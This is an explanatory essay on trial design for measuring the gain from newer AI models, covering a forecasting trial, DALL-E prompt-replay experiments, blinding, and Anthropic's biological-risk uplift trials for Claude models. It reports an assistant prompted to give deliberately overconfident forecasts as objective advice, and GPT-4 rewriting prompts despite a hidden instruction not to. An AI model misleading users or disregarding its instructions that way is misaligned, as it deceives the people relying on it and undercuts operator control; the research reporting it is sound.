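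Every participant had to send at least one message to a chatbot in a window that resembled ChatGPT. Two groups used GPT-4-Turbo. For one group, a long prompt instructed the model to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptionally accurate record in forecasting tournaments. For the other, the prompt instructed it to make extreme, overconfident predictions that ignored historical trends and to present them as objective advice. The control group used text-davinci-003 with a prompt of two short sentences, which instructed it to be helpful and not to provide forecasts.

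### How the trial scored a forecast

A participant's error on a question is the distance between the forecast and the true value. If somebody predicts that 1,300 ships will pass through a canal and 1,000 do, the error is 300 ships. Questions about ships and exchange rates have different units, so Schoenegger and colleagues divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on the same question to get a score, where lower is better. If the standard deviation is 200 ships, the score is 300 ÷ 200 = 1.5. If the same person is wrong by 6 roubles on an exchange rate question where the standard deviation is 12, the score there is 0.5, and the average over the two questions is 1.0.

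People could enter any number, and a single answer of a million ships would have scored 4,995. The researchers therefore replaced the most extreme 5% of errors at each end with less extreme values, and limited the scores again at three standard deviations after the division. They had planned to apply the first limit only to the control group, but extended it to all groups because outliers had made the groups' averages differ by up to a factor of a thousand on some questions. The change was sensible and they disclosed it, but the results depend a good deal on how one treats extreme answers.

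| Average error | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Arrivals by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted online | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| All six | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
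| Without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Across all six questions, forecasters with the superforecasting assistant had 24% less error than the control group, and those with the overconfident assistant had 28% less. Both differences from the control group are far larger than chance would produce, but the difference between the two assistants is not significant (p = 0.39).

The Bitcoin question concerned the network's hash rate, a measure of its total computing power. Many people seem to have confused it with the price of a bitcoin in dollars, a far smaller number. This question contributed about half of the superforecasting group's total error. Without it, the improvements are 41% with the superforecasting assistant and 29% with the overconfident one, and the gap between the assistants becomes significant (p = 0.024). Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not plan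 this exclusion in advance.

All four percentages appear in the version that Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) published in *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems*. The first public draft, from February 2024, had slightly different figures of 23% overall, and 43% and 28% without the Bitcoin question.

### A weaker model that was also forbidden to forecast

Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that their result reflects both the difference between the models and the ban on forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that the trial does not isolate the mechanism behind the gain.

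The trial does show that one package, GPT-4-Turbo with a prompt that allows forecasts, beat another, text-davinci-003 with a prompt that forbids them. Merely having a chat window open can't explain the difference, since all three groups had one. And because the two GPT-4-Turbo groups shared a model, any difference between them comes from the prompt. Several other things remain unknown:

- How well people would have done with text-davinci-003 if it had been free to forecast. The researchers write that it was unable to hold a numerical discussion about the future, but they had also told it not to, and they published no test of its own forecasts.
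- How much GPT-4-Turbo would have helped under the same ban. It could still have explained that a hash rate is not a price.
- Whether control participants gave up on their assistant. Somebody who asks for a forecast and gets a refusal has little reason to ask again.
- Whether any of the groups did better than people with no AI.

The first draft claimed that people with an assistant forecast significantly better than they would have alone. The revised paper drops this claim and lists the lack of a no-AI arm as a limitation, though it considers an overall harmful effect unlikely. One reason it gives for using text-davinci-003 as the control is that the model was roughly as capable as free chatbots, and so gave little advantage over having no assistant. That argument is fair for the model but weaker for the control condition, because users of a free chatbot could at least ask it for a numerical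 forecast.

### Why bad advice helped

If good advice had caused the gain, worse advice should have produced a smaller one. When the researchers asked both GPT-4-Turbo assistants for direct forecasts, the superforecasting assistant's errors ranged from 4% to 55%. The overconfident assistant's forecasts were all too high, by 13% to 471%, and were less accurate on every question. Yet its users had lower errors than the superforecasting assistant's users on three of the six questions.

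Removing the Bitcoin question puts the better assistant ahead, as expected. It doesn't explain why an assistant designed to mislead people still cut their error by 29%.

The overconfident assistant may have helped simply by giving people numbers of roughly the right size, since even a number that is wrong by half has about the right number of digits. This explanation fits the data at least as well as Schoenegger and colleagues' suggestion that the conversation may have helped by making people think in numbers and deliberate. On the flights question, users of the overconfident assistant had an average error of 0.03 units, and the assistant's own forecast was 46% too high. If its users were wrong by about as much, one unit was around 15 times the true number of flights. On that scale, almost no forecast would score badly unless it was wildly wrong. According to the paper's appendix, most of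 the overconfident group's advantage came from having fewer forecasts at the outer limit.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a small experiment in which 69 participants moved roughly 55–65% of the way from their first forecast towards an AI system's recommendation. Suppose the true value is 1,000, the assistant recommends 1,460, and people move 60% of the way. A participant who starts at 1,100 ends at 1,316, so the error rises from 100 to 316. Another who starts at 100,000 ends at 40,876, so the error falls from 99,000 to 39,876. The average error falls by more than half, even though the more accurate forecaster got worse.

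The medians, which a few extreme answers barely affect, support this reading. Without the Bitcoin question, the score based on each group's median was 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.28 with the overconfident one. The overconfident group's median forecasts were therefore further from the truth than the control group's, even though its average error was lower. With the Bitcoin question included, the overconfident group also had the best median-based score (0.41, against 0.55 for the control group), presumably because so many people in the other groups had the wrong quantity in mind.

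The superforecasting assistant's advice may still have been useful, since its users did best on the questions about arrivals, papers and roubles. But some of its 24% advantage probably came simply from giving users a plausible number, which a weaker model might also have done if its prompt had allowed it.

### Both models under both prompts

The remedy is the same as for coding models and tools: test both models under both prompts, a two-by-two design. The forecasting trial filled only two of the four cells:

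| | Forecasts forbidden | Forecasts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.89 | not tested |
| Newer model | not tested | 0.68 |

The trial's results are compatible with three explanations. If only the model's capability mattered, the lower left cell would be 0.68 and the upper right one 0.89. If only its permission to forecast mattered, the values would be reversed. If people benefit only from a capable model that is also allowed to forecast, both cells would be 0.89.

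Now suppose, with invented values for the empty cells, that the older model with forecasts allowed gives an error of 0.80 and the newer model with forecasts forbidden gives 0.84. The capability effect is the fall in error from changing the model while the prompt stays the same:

forecasts forbidden: 0.89 − 0.84 = 0.05

forecasts allowed: 0.80 − 0.68 = 0.12

average capability effect: (0.05 + 0.12) ÷ 2 = 0.085

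The prompt effect is the fall from changing the prompt while the model stays the same:

older model: 0.89 − 0.80 = 0.09

newer model: 0.84 − 0.68 = 0.16

average prompt effect: (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 2 = 0.125

The interaction is the amount by which one effect depends on the other, and it is the same whichever effect is used to calculate it: 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. The total improvement of 0.21 over the control group therefore consists of 0.05 from the better model alone, 0.09 from the permissive prompt alone and 0.07 that appears only when people get both. For an organization that already lets its chatbot make forecasts, the relevant figure is 0.12, which is what an upgrade would add for its staff.

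A fifth group without AI would show whether the control assistant, a restricted older model, affected accuracy. If that group's error were 0.95, the control assistant would have helped slightly, and the total effect of the newer model with forecasts allowed would be 0.27. If the error were 0.85, the control assistant would have made forecasts worse, and the total effect would be 0.17, less than the 0.21 the trial reported.

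A third condition could use the overconfident prompt, but a plain prompt that allows forecasts without any coaching might be more useful, because the superforecasting prompt both allowed numerical forecasts and taught a method. The method may matter less than allowing the forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested many prompts on models forecasting alone and found mostly small changes in accuracy. One prompt written by a superforecaster seemed to make the forecasts worse.

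This design needs more participants. Scores within the groups had a standard deviation of about 0.54. The average effects use all four cells, so they need only half as many people per cell as a comparison of two groups, while the interaction needs twice as many. With the invented figures, 80% power would require about 150 people per cell for the prompt effect, 320 for the capability effect and 1,900 for the interaction. Dividing the original 991 participants among five groups would put about 198 in each, enough only for the prompt effect.

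### Newer forecasting trials

Nobody appears to have replicated the trial or run the two-by-two version. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), an observational study of forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, still recommended a randomized experiment with and without AI for stronger causal evidence.

An assistant may sometimes make forecasts worse. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price, then had them consult either ChatGPT or one another. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate than before, while those who talked to peers improved. One share price is weak evidence, and an unusually bullish or bearish month could reverse the result. Still, the study makes the lack of a no-AI arm in Schoenegger's trial harder to dismiss.

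*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), a small pilot, comes closest to testing permitted content. Teams answered yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket, either without AI or with one of four models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 3 Pro. Their answers were scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), here multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 25.

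People without AI scored 14.7, where lower is better. Ming reports scores for the 42 people with AI only in three groups, sorted afterwards by how they had worked: 24 who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 10.4, nine who used it to confirm their own guess scored 31.7, and nine who reasoned back and forth with it scored 3.8. The average weighted by group size is about 13.6, barely better than no AI. Because people were sorted afterwards, the results can't show that the way they worked caused their scores. Despite its title, the preprint does not break down the assisted forecasts by model, so it gives no estimate of what a stronger model added.

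Another 30 people worked with a version of the weakest model that Ming had retrained to ask questions and withhold answers. Those who would otherwise have copied scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. This suggests that the ban on forecasts in Schoenegger's control group could have mattered a lot. But Ming's restricted group was a separate pool, and it differed from most of the main pool in both the model used and whether the model gave answers, so the pilot confounds these two differences, as Schoenegger's trial did.

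Banning an assistant from giving forecasts also takes away more of its usefulness now than it did in 2023. All four of Ming's models, working alone, scored between 4.6 and 7.1, far better than the unaided participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human scores date from July 2024 and come from individuals working largely alone. Whether or not models match superforecasters, the ordinary participants in these trials now have a strong reason to copy the model's forecast. If the control assistant refused to give one, the newer model would look better mainly because of that refusal.

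## Participants who were not told which model they had

When an assistant refuses to make a forecast, its user may suspect that other participants have a better tool, and may put in less effort as a result. Researchers use blinding to prevent this. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a large trial in which participants didn't know whether they had an older or a newer model. The researchers separated the better model's contribution from the changes in how people used it. The models were image generators, which turn a written description into a picture, so the results don't carry over directly to chatbots.

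### Copying a picture

In December 2023, Jahani and colleagues asked people on Prolific to reproduce a target picture, such as a photograph of a woman with a shopping basket. Participants had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and they saw the resulting image after each one. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the top 20%. The analysis covers 1,893 of the 2,059 participants and leaves out the rest, mainly because they wrote fewer than ten prompts.

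The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three systems: OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 automatically rewording and expanding each prompt before the image model received it. All three had the same interface, which resembled ChatGPT. Participants did not know which model they had or that they had been randomized. No group worked without AI, so the trial measures only the differences between the three systems.

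The researchers scored each image using CLIP, a model that converts a picture into a list of numbers. The score is the cosine similarity between the list for the participant's image and the list for the target, with 1 being a perfect match. Because the same prompt gives a different picture each time, they generated ten images per prompt and averaged the scores.

Images from DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than images from DALL-E 2 (95% interval 0.0104 to 0.0224), a modest gain of about 0.19 standard deviations.

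People with DALL-E 3 also wrote prompts that were 24% longer and kept more of the wording from their previous attempt. The extra words were probably useful description, since nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the prompts in both groups. These participants had not been told that their model could follow detailed instructions, so they presumably found out by trying. According to a line fitted through the ten attempts, the gap between the groups grew from about 0.013 on the first attempt to 0.022 on the tenth. A trial with only one attempt would therefore have found a gap about 40% smaller than one that measured the tenth.

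### Replaying the prompts

To find out how much of the gain came from the longer prompts, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts through the other group's model. They also regenerated the images for the original pairings, because OpenAI might have changed its models since the experiment. The table shows the average scores, with the score for DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2 set to zero.

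| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts by DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts by DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The calculation upgrades the model first and the prompts second:

model part: 0.0084 − 0 = 0.0084, or 51% of the gain

prompting part: 0.0164 − 0.0084 = 0.0080, or about 48%

(The paper gives 0.0079 for the prompting part, presumably because of rounding.)

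The gain splits evenly only if the model changes first. If the prompts change first, they add 0.0020, or 12% of the gain, and the model adds the other 0.0144, or 88%. As in the forecasting example with two models and two prompts, part of the gain appears only when both change: 0.0164 − 0.0084 − 0.0020 = 0.0060, or 37%. Longer prompts helped little or not at all on DALL-E 2, apparently because it could not use the extra detail.

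The researchers' order is right for a company that upgrades a model while its staff keep using their old prompts. On these figures, the company would get about half of the possible improvement until they adapted their prompts. The figures do not show that better prompting could have delivered half of the improvement without the new model.

The size of the prompting part is also very uncertain because it comes from comparing two different groups of people, whereas the model part is precise because it compares the same prompts on two models. The prompting part's p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or 6% to 90% of the total gain. A second similarity measure, DreamSim, gave a split of 54% and 45%, but it used the same participants, so it does little to reduce this uncertainty.

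Replaying prompts is harder with a chatbot than with DALL-E, which had no memory in this experiment and so handled each prompt separately. In a conversation, a user's second message responds to the model's first answer, and the user would have written something else if another model had answered differently. Researchers can therefore replay an opening message through another language model, but not a whole conversation.

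### Automatic rewriting

Having GPT-4 rewrite participants' prompts removed 58% of the benefit of using DALL-E 3 instead of DALL-E 2. Participants whose prompts were rewritten scored 0.0069 above the DALL-E 2 group, compared with 0.0164 for those who used DALL-E 3 without full rewriting. GPT-4 often added details that were not in the target picture or slightly changed what the participant had asked for.

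The published 95% interval for this loss, 40% to 76%, looks too narrow. A rough calculation from the paper's other figures gives about 20% to 95%, which still excludes zero.

The comparison probably also understates the harm from rewriting, because the researchers could not switch it off. For the plain DALL-E 3 group, they added a hidden instruction for GPT-4 to leave the prompt alone, and GPT-4 still altered 59% of the prompts, though less heavily. If the researchers had compared DALL-E 2 only with DALL-E 3 as OpenAI supplied it, they would have reported an increment of 0.0069 and might have blamed the image model for a problem caused by GPT-4's rewriting.

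### Designing a logo

The published version of Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) added a second experiment, from the summer of 2025, in which 1,857 people used the same three systems to design a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont. Because there was no target picture to compare the logos against, the researchers used a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to judge which of two logos fitted the brief better. They turned nearly 21 million of these judgments into quality scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking items from pairwise comparisons.

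DALL-E 3 was ahead by 0.81 points. On the usual scale for these scores, a logo with that advantage wins about 69% of contests. The model accounted for 93% of the gain and prompting for 7%, although prompts were again about 25% longer with DALL-E 3. Rewriting made no clear difference (3% better, with an interval from 6% worse to 12% better).

Jahani and colleagues conclude that adapting prompts matters much more when people aim at a fixed target than when the task is open-ended. Converting both results to standard deviations makes the contrast less impressive:

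| | Model part | Prompting part |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a picture | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Designing a logo | 0.53 | 0.04 |

Prompting's share of the gain fell from 48% to 7% mostly because the part due to the model was five times as large. The prompting effect went from 0.09 to 0.04 standard deviations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The logo scores also came from single images, not averages of ten, and the extra noise makes any effect look smaller in standard deviations. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that better prompts helped less with logos, though they do show that the model mattered much more, at least as rated by GPT-4.1 nano.

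### Whether people could recognise a language model

These experiments were unusually easy to blind. Participants used one image generator for one short session and had no reason to think that anyone else had a better one. Chatbot trials may be harder to blind, because many people now use a chatbot every day and a consent form may tell them that the trial compares two versions.

The simplest way for participants to identify a chatbot is to ask which model it is. Researchers can instruct both models not to give their names, but asking about recent events may work just as well, because a model without web search has little information about events after its training data ends. In Schoenegger and colleagues' forecasting trial, GPT-4-Turbo's training data ran to April 2023 and text-davinci-003's ended in 2021, so a participant could probably have told them apart by asking who won the 2022 football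 World Cup.

Response speed is another cue, and in product tests it also affects results directly. Refusals are a third cue. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher who noticed that a publicly available model had begun to refuse more requests under the same name, and concluded that its developer had updated it. A participant who has used a model for months could draw similar conclusions from which requests it refuses.

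Style may be the hardest cue to hide. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was colder and terser, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. The complaints suggest that regular users notice changes in tone and may care about them a great deal. They are weaker evidence that users could identify a model in a blinded trial, because OpenAI had announced the change and users knew what to look for.

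Researchers can remove some of these cues without affecting the comparison, for example by giving both models web search or neither. Other cues are part of what makes one model more useful than the other. If the newer model refuses fewer reasonable requests, forcing it to refuse as often as the older one would improve the blinding, but the trial would no longer measure the full improvement a buyer gets from the newer model.

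Blinding isn't always desirable. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that researchers can treat participants' expectations as a bias to remove or as a normal feature of using AI. When an employer announces an upgrade, the staff's enthusiasm is part of the result for as long as it lasts. Blinding matters more when a trial is meant to compare the models themselves.

### Disappointment and outside help

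People who recognise that they have the weaker model may respond in several ways, and the responses bias the increment in different directions.

| Response | Effect on the measured increment |
|---|---|
| Older-model users lose heart and try less | Too large |
| Older-model users work harder to keep up | Too small |
| Older-model users turn to a better model outside the trial | Too small |
| Newer-model users feel privileged and try harder | Too large |
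| Newer-model users miss an older model they preferred | Too small |

The last row follows from the GPT-4o episode. Participants in the older-model group may have the model they like best, although researchers tend to assume that any disappointment will be in that group.

Participants' use of outside models is a serious problem for trials with an older-model arm, because a better model is often free and easy to open in a browser. An interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study contrasted this with drug trials, in which the control group probably cannot get the drug. Participants in an older-model arm may feel less guilty about using an outside model than people in a no-AI arm, since the researchers have already allowed them to use AI.

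In the invented trial from earlier, a task takes 48 minutes with the older model and 40 with the newer one. If a quarter of the older-model group secretly use a model as good as the newer one, that group's average is 0.75 × 48 + 0.25 × 40 = 46 minutes, and the reported increment is 6 minutes instead of 8. If that quarter use an even better model and take 36 minutes, the group averages 45 minutes and the reported increment is 5.

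Participants who lose interest because the older model disappoints them can offset the effect of those who secretly switch to a newer one. Suppose that a quarter of the older-model group switch and finish in 40 minutes, another quarter stay but lose interest and take 56, and the rest take the usual 48. The average is still 48 minutes, so the trial reports the right increment even though half the group switched or lost interest. The two biases would cancel only by luck, but a plausible result is no reason to assume that neither occurred.

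### Asking participants to guess

Researchers can check blinding directly by asking participants which model they think they had. Jahani and colleagues surveyed participants after the picture experiment about their skills, occupations and attitudes to AI, but the survey items they list do not include this question. The participants received no information about the model, but it is unclear whether any of them guessed which one they had.

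The biostatistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed a simple way to summarize the answers in 2004. For each group separately:

blinding index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) ÷ all answers

"Don't know" counts as an answer. The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly and 0 if correct and incorrect guesses balance. Suppose each group has 200 people:

| | Guessed newer | Guessed older | Don't know | Index |
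|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer-model group | 100 | 40 | 60 | (100 − 40) ÷ 200 = 0.30 |
| Older-model group | 30 | 110 | 60 | (110 − 30) ÷ 200 = 0.40 |

Both groups guessed correctly much more often than not, so the blinding largely failed.

If 90 people in the older-model group had guessed newer and 50 older, the index for that group would be (50 − 90) ÷ 200 = −0.20. In both groups, most people who guessed would have believed they had the newer model, perhaps out of wishful thinking. Because their beliefs would have been almost the same in the two groups, expectancy effects would largely cancel out.

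The sum of the two indexes measures how much beliefs differ between the groups: 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 in the first case and 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 in the second. Suppose that people who believe they have the newer model finish two minutes sooner than they otherwise would, and people who believe they have the older one take two minutes longer. The bias is then 2 × 0.70 = 1.4 minutes in the first case, so the measured difference is 9.4 minutes instead of 8. In the second case the bias is 0.2 minutes.

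The index is imprecise in small trials. With 200 people, an index of 0.30 has a margin of error of about 0.11. With 30 people, roughly the size of each condition in RealHumanEval, the margin is about 0.28, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02, which is nearly intact blinding, to 0.58, which is a substantial failure.

A high blinding index doesn't always mean that the blinding failed. A participant who finishes early may conclude that they had the newer model, in which case the model's usefulness led to the guess rather than the guess affecting the result. Asking participants to guess after the first few messages and again at the end helps to distinguish these two explanations, because early guesses depend more on the model's style and speed. Asking what they based each guess on also helps. The early question may make participants wonder which model they have when they otherwise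 wouldn't, so researchers could ask it of a random half of each group and check whether it changed the results.

Analysing only the participants who guessed wrongly would be a mistaken way to correct for poor blinding, because it would make the newer model's advantage over the older one look too small. The wrong guessers are likely to be people for whom the older model worked unusually well or the newer one worked badly.

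### Recording expectations and outside use

Participants may correctly guess that they have the older model and still think it perfectly adequate, so researchers can also ask how long they expect a task to take, once before assignment and again after a few minutes with the model. Randomization should make the first answers similar in both groups. If the older-model group then expects the task to take longer, before anyone has finished one, those participants may be disappointed, and the researchers can check whether they also sent fewer messages or stopped early.

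Participants' expectations cannot replace measured results. In METR's 2025 trial with experienced open-source programmers, participants expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed AI had reduced it by 20%, but AI had made them 19% slower. That trial compared AI with no AI, but people who use two models may misjudge the difference between the models just as badly.

Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that researchers can limit the use of AI tools from outside the study by lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI websites on the network, monitoring what the control group uses, and designing payments that reward compliance. Participants can still reach AI tools on their phones, so some practitioners also suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay.

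The interviewees proposed excluding the data of people who broke the rules, but this can introduce a new bias because participants are most likely to abandon the older model when it works poorly for them. Removing them leaves the people it suited, which makes the older model look better and the increment too small. It is safer to report the result for everyone as assigned, then use the recorded rate of outside use to estimate how much that use changed the increment. In the invented trial, the observed increment was 6 minutes and a quarter of the older-model group had used an equally good model elsewhere, so the estimate is 6 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 8 minutes. This assumes that the outside model was exactly as good as the newer one, that nobody in the newer-model group used an outside model, and that those who switched would have gained as much from the newer model as those who did not.

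Readers can do this calculation only if researchers publish the rate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists unsanctioned model use as a threat to valid results and recommends monitoring compliance, but notes that studies often don't report how they monitored it. In a trial with an older-model arm, researchers should log which outside models people used and how often. Using another weak chatbot hardly affects the comparison, but a participant who used the newest model available may have had more help than anyone in the newer-model group.

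## Biological-risk trials with successive Claude models

Biological-risk trials measure how much an AI model helps people with written planning tasks related to biological weapons. A biased increment in one of these trials can affect which safeguards a developer puts on a new model, whereas in a trial of image generators it has few consequences outside the trial. Most published biological-risk trials with more than one model come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

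Anthropic runs these trials under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules that ties a model's safeguards to its abilities. Under the version in force in 2025, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use biological weapons needed protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). A model that could substantially help a state programme would need ASL-4. The trials are mainly meant to rule out the need for these levels. If people do only slightly better with the model than without it, that supports releasing it under the lower level. Where possible, participants get a version without its usual safeguards, because Anthropic wants to know what the model could do for somebody who got around them.

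Few companies publish such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six developers it covers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and the internet

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and the more capable Claude Opus 4 together in May 2025. Their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2025), which describes their safety tests, includes a trial with three groups of 8–10 novices. Each participant had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, the second also had Sonnet 4, and the third had Opus 4 in addition to those resources. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

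| | Average score | Uplift over internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

According to Anthropic's threat analysis, uplift of up to 2.8× would keep risk acceptable, and uplift of 5× or more would add significant risk. With an internet-only average of 25%, the lower threshold corresponds to a score of 70%. No score could have met the upper threshold, because a perfect score would have been an uplift of 4×. Anthropic also gives the upper threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8 but does not define the term.

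Opus 4's result was therefore in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3 protections, so it released the model with them as a precaution. It released Sonnet 4 under the lower ASL-2 standard. As further evidence, Deloitte's experts questioned the models directly and found that Sonnet 4 performed much like its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, and clearly below Opus 4.

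Sonnet 4 was in the trial because Anthropic needed a decision about it too, but its group also works as an older-model arm. The increment is the ratio of the two uplifts, and the internet-only score cancels out:

(63 ÷ 25) ÷ (42 ÷ 25) = 63 ÷ 42 = 1.5

People who used Opus 4 scored about 50% higher than people who used Sonnet 4. The difference between the released models is probably smaller, because the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version that Anthropic thinks was less capable. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned people to groups at random or whether they knew which model they were using.

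### How uncertain the ratios are

Anthropic also doesn't say what "±" means. It could plausibly be a 95% margin of error or the standard deviation among participants. A standard error is unlikely because, with nine people per group, a standard error of 13 points implies a standard deviation of 39, which would require almost everyone to score close to 0 or 100%.

For a ratio of two averages, the relative errors combine approximately as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the figures are 95% margins:

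√[(13/63)² + (11/42)²] ≈ 0.33

The interval runs from 1.5 ÷ e^0.33 to 1.5 × e^0.33, or from about 1.1 to 2.1. If they are standard deviations, dividing by √9 gives the standard errors, and the interval is narrower. The same calculation works for the other ratios:

| | Estimate | If ± is a 95% margin | If ± is a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 ÷ internet only | 2.5 | 1.4 to 4.4 | 1.7 to 3.6 |
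| Sonnet 4 ÷ internet only | 1.7 | 0.9 to 3.0 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Opus 4 ÷ Sonnet 4 | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.1 | 1.2 to 1.9 |

So Opus 4 could plausibly be from slightly better than Sonnet 4 to about twice as good. On the wider reading, the 2.8× threshold falls within both models' intervals, so the trial alone could not have justified assigning them different safety levels.

The ratio between the two models is the most precise of the three. The internet-only average is so low that its 13-point error is half its value, and this error affects both uplift figures but not the comparison between the models. Measured in points, however, Opus 4's lead over Sonnet 4 (21 ± 17, with 95% margins) is less certain relative to its size than its lead over the internet-only group (38 ± 18).

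### Opus 4.5 and groups from earlier trials

In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported a harder trial aimed at the ASL-4 threshold. Participants with PhD-level expertise wrote protocols related to virology. Graders scored each protocol from 0 to 1 and counted how many of 18 possible critical failures it contained, any one of which would probably make it unworkable.

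Anthropic compared Opus 4.5 with Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7, but neither earlier model was an arm of the new trial. Their results came from previous trials with their own internet-only groups. Dividing each model's score by its published uplift recovers the score of its comparison group:

| | Score with the model | Internet-only score (implied) | Uplift | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32× | 9.57 |
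| Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82× | 8.36 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97× | 5.8 |

The measured improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 depends on how one compares the trials. Raw scores were 34% higher with Opus 4.5, but participants in that trial had four days instead of two, and the internet-only group also did better with more time. Anthropic therefore calculated each uplift relative to the trial's own comparison group. The ratio of the uplifts is 1.97 ÷ 1.82 = 1.08, an improvement of 8%. This correction is right if extra time raises everybody's score by the same percentage. If extra time instead adds the same number of points, the correction lowers the Opus 4.5 score from 0.668 to about 0.60, and the improvement is 21%.

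Anthropic had registered two warning levels in advance, uplift above 2× and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. Opus 4.5 fell just short of the first. Its users averaged 0.668 and would have needed about 0.68, a gap far smaller than any plausible margin of error with ten people in the group. Anthropic concluded that the model did not need ASL-4 protections but conceded that the case was less clear than it would have liked.

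### What changed in 2026

Anthropic repeated the virology trial with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and the newer model appeared to do worse. Its users averaged a score of 0.52 and 6.6 critical failures, compared with 0.61 and 5.6 for users of Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 group had three days instead of four, which might explain the drop.

The score for Opus 4.5 had fallen from 0.668 to 0.61 since November, without explanation, while the score for Opus 4 stayed at 0.50. If the internet-only score did not change, Opus 4.5's uplift becomes 0.61 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 1.8×, the same as Opus 4's, and the 8% increment disappears. Regrading may have changed the internet-only score too, so this calculation only illustrates how a small change in scores can erase a small increment.

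A second trial for the same model split twenty biologists with PhDs between a model group and an internet-only group. The model group scored about twice as high. Anthropic also reports no statistically significant difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. With about ten people per group, such a comparison has 80% power only for differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a considerable improvement.

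The April 2026 virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview had the clearest older-model arm. Anthropic lists four arms: six people with only the internet, ten with the older Opus 4.6, twelve with Mythos Preview, and five runs of Mythos Preview as an agent with no participant. People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and those with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The agent runs averaged 4.0, so having a biologist involved did not visibly improve the result.

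Anthropic may have reused its February participants as the Opus 4.6 group in this trial, since the group's average of 6.6 failures and three-day limit match the February results. If so, nobody randomized participants between the two models, and differences in recruitment could explain part of the gap.

Mythos Preview's lead of 2.3 failures over Opus 4.6 would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation among participants was below about 2.6 failures. Anthropic doesn't give the standard deviation in its text. It describes the protocols written with Mythos Preview as significantly better than the internet-only group's but only better "on average" than those written with Opus 4.6, which suggests that the lead was not significant.

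An unofficial summary, jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives 11.6 failures for the internet-only group. If that is correct, the group using Mythos Preview had 7.3 fewer failures than the internet-only group, and about a third of that reduction was improvement over Opus 4.6. The improvement over Opus 4.5, which had fewer failures than Opus 4.6, was 1.3 failures.

| System card | Internet-only group | Comparison with other Claude models |
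|---|---|---|
| Claude 4, May 2025 | Same trial | Sonnet 4 in the same trial |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Same trial | Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 from earlier trials |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Same trial | Opus 4.5 and Opus 4 from earlier trials |
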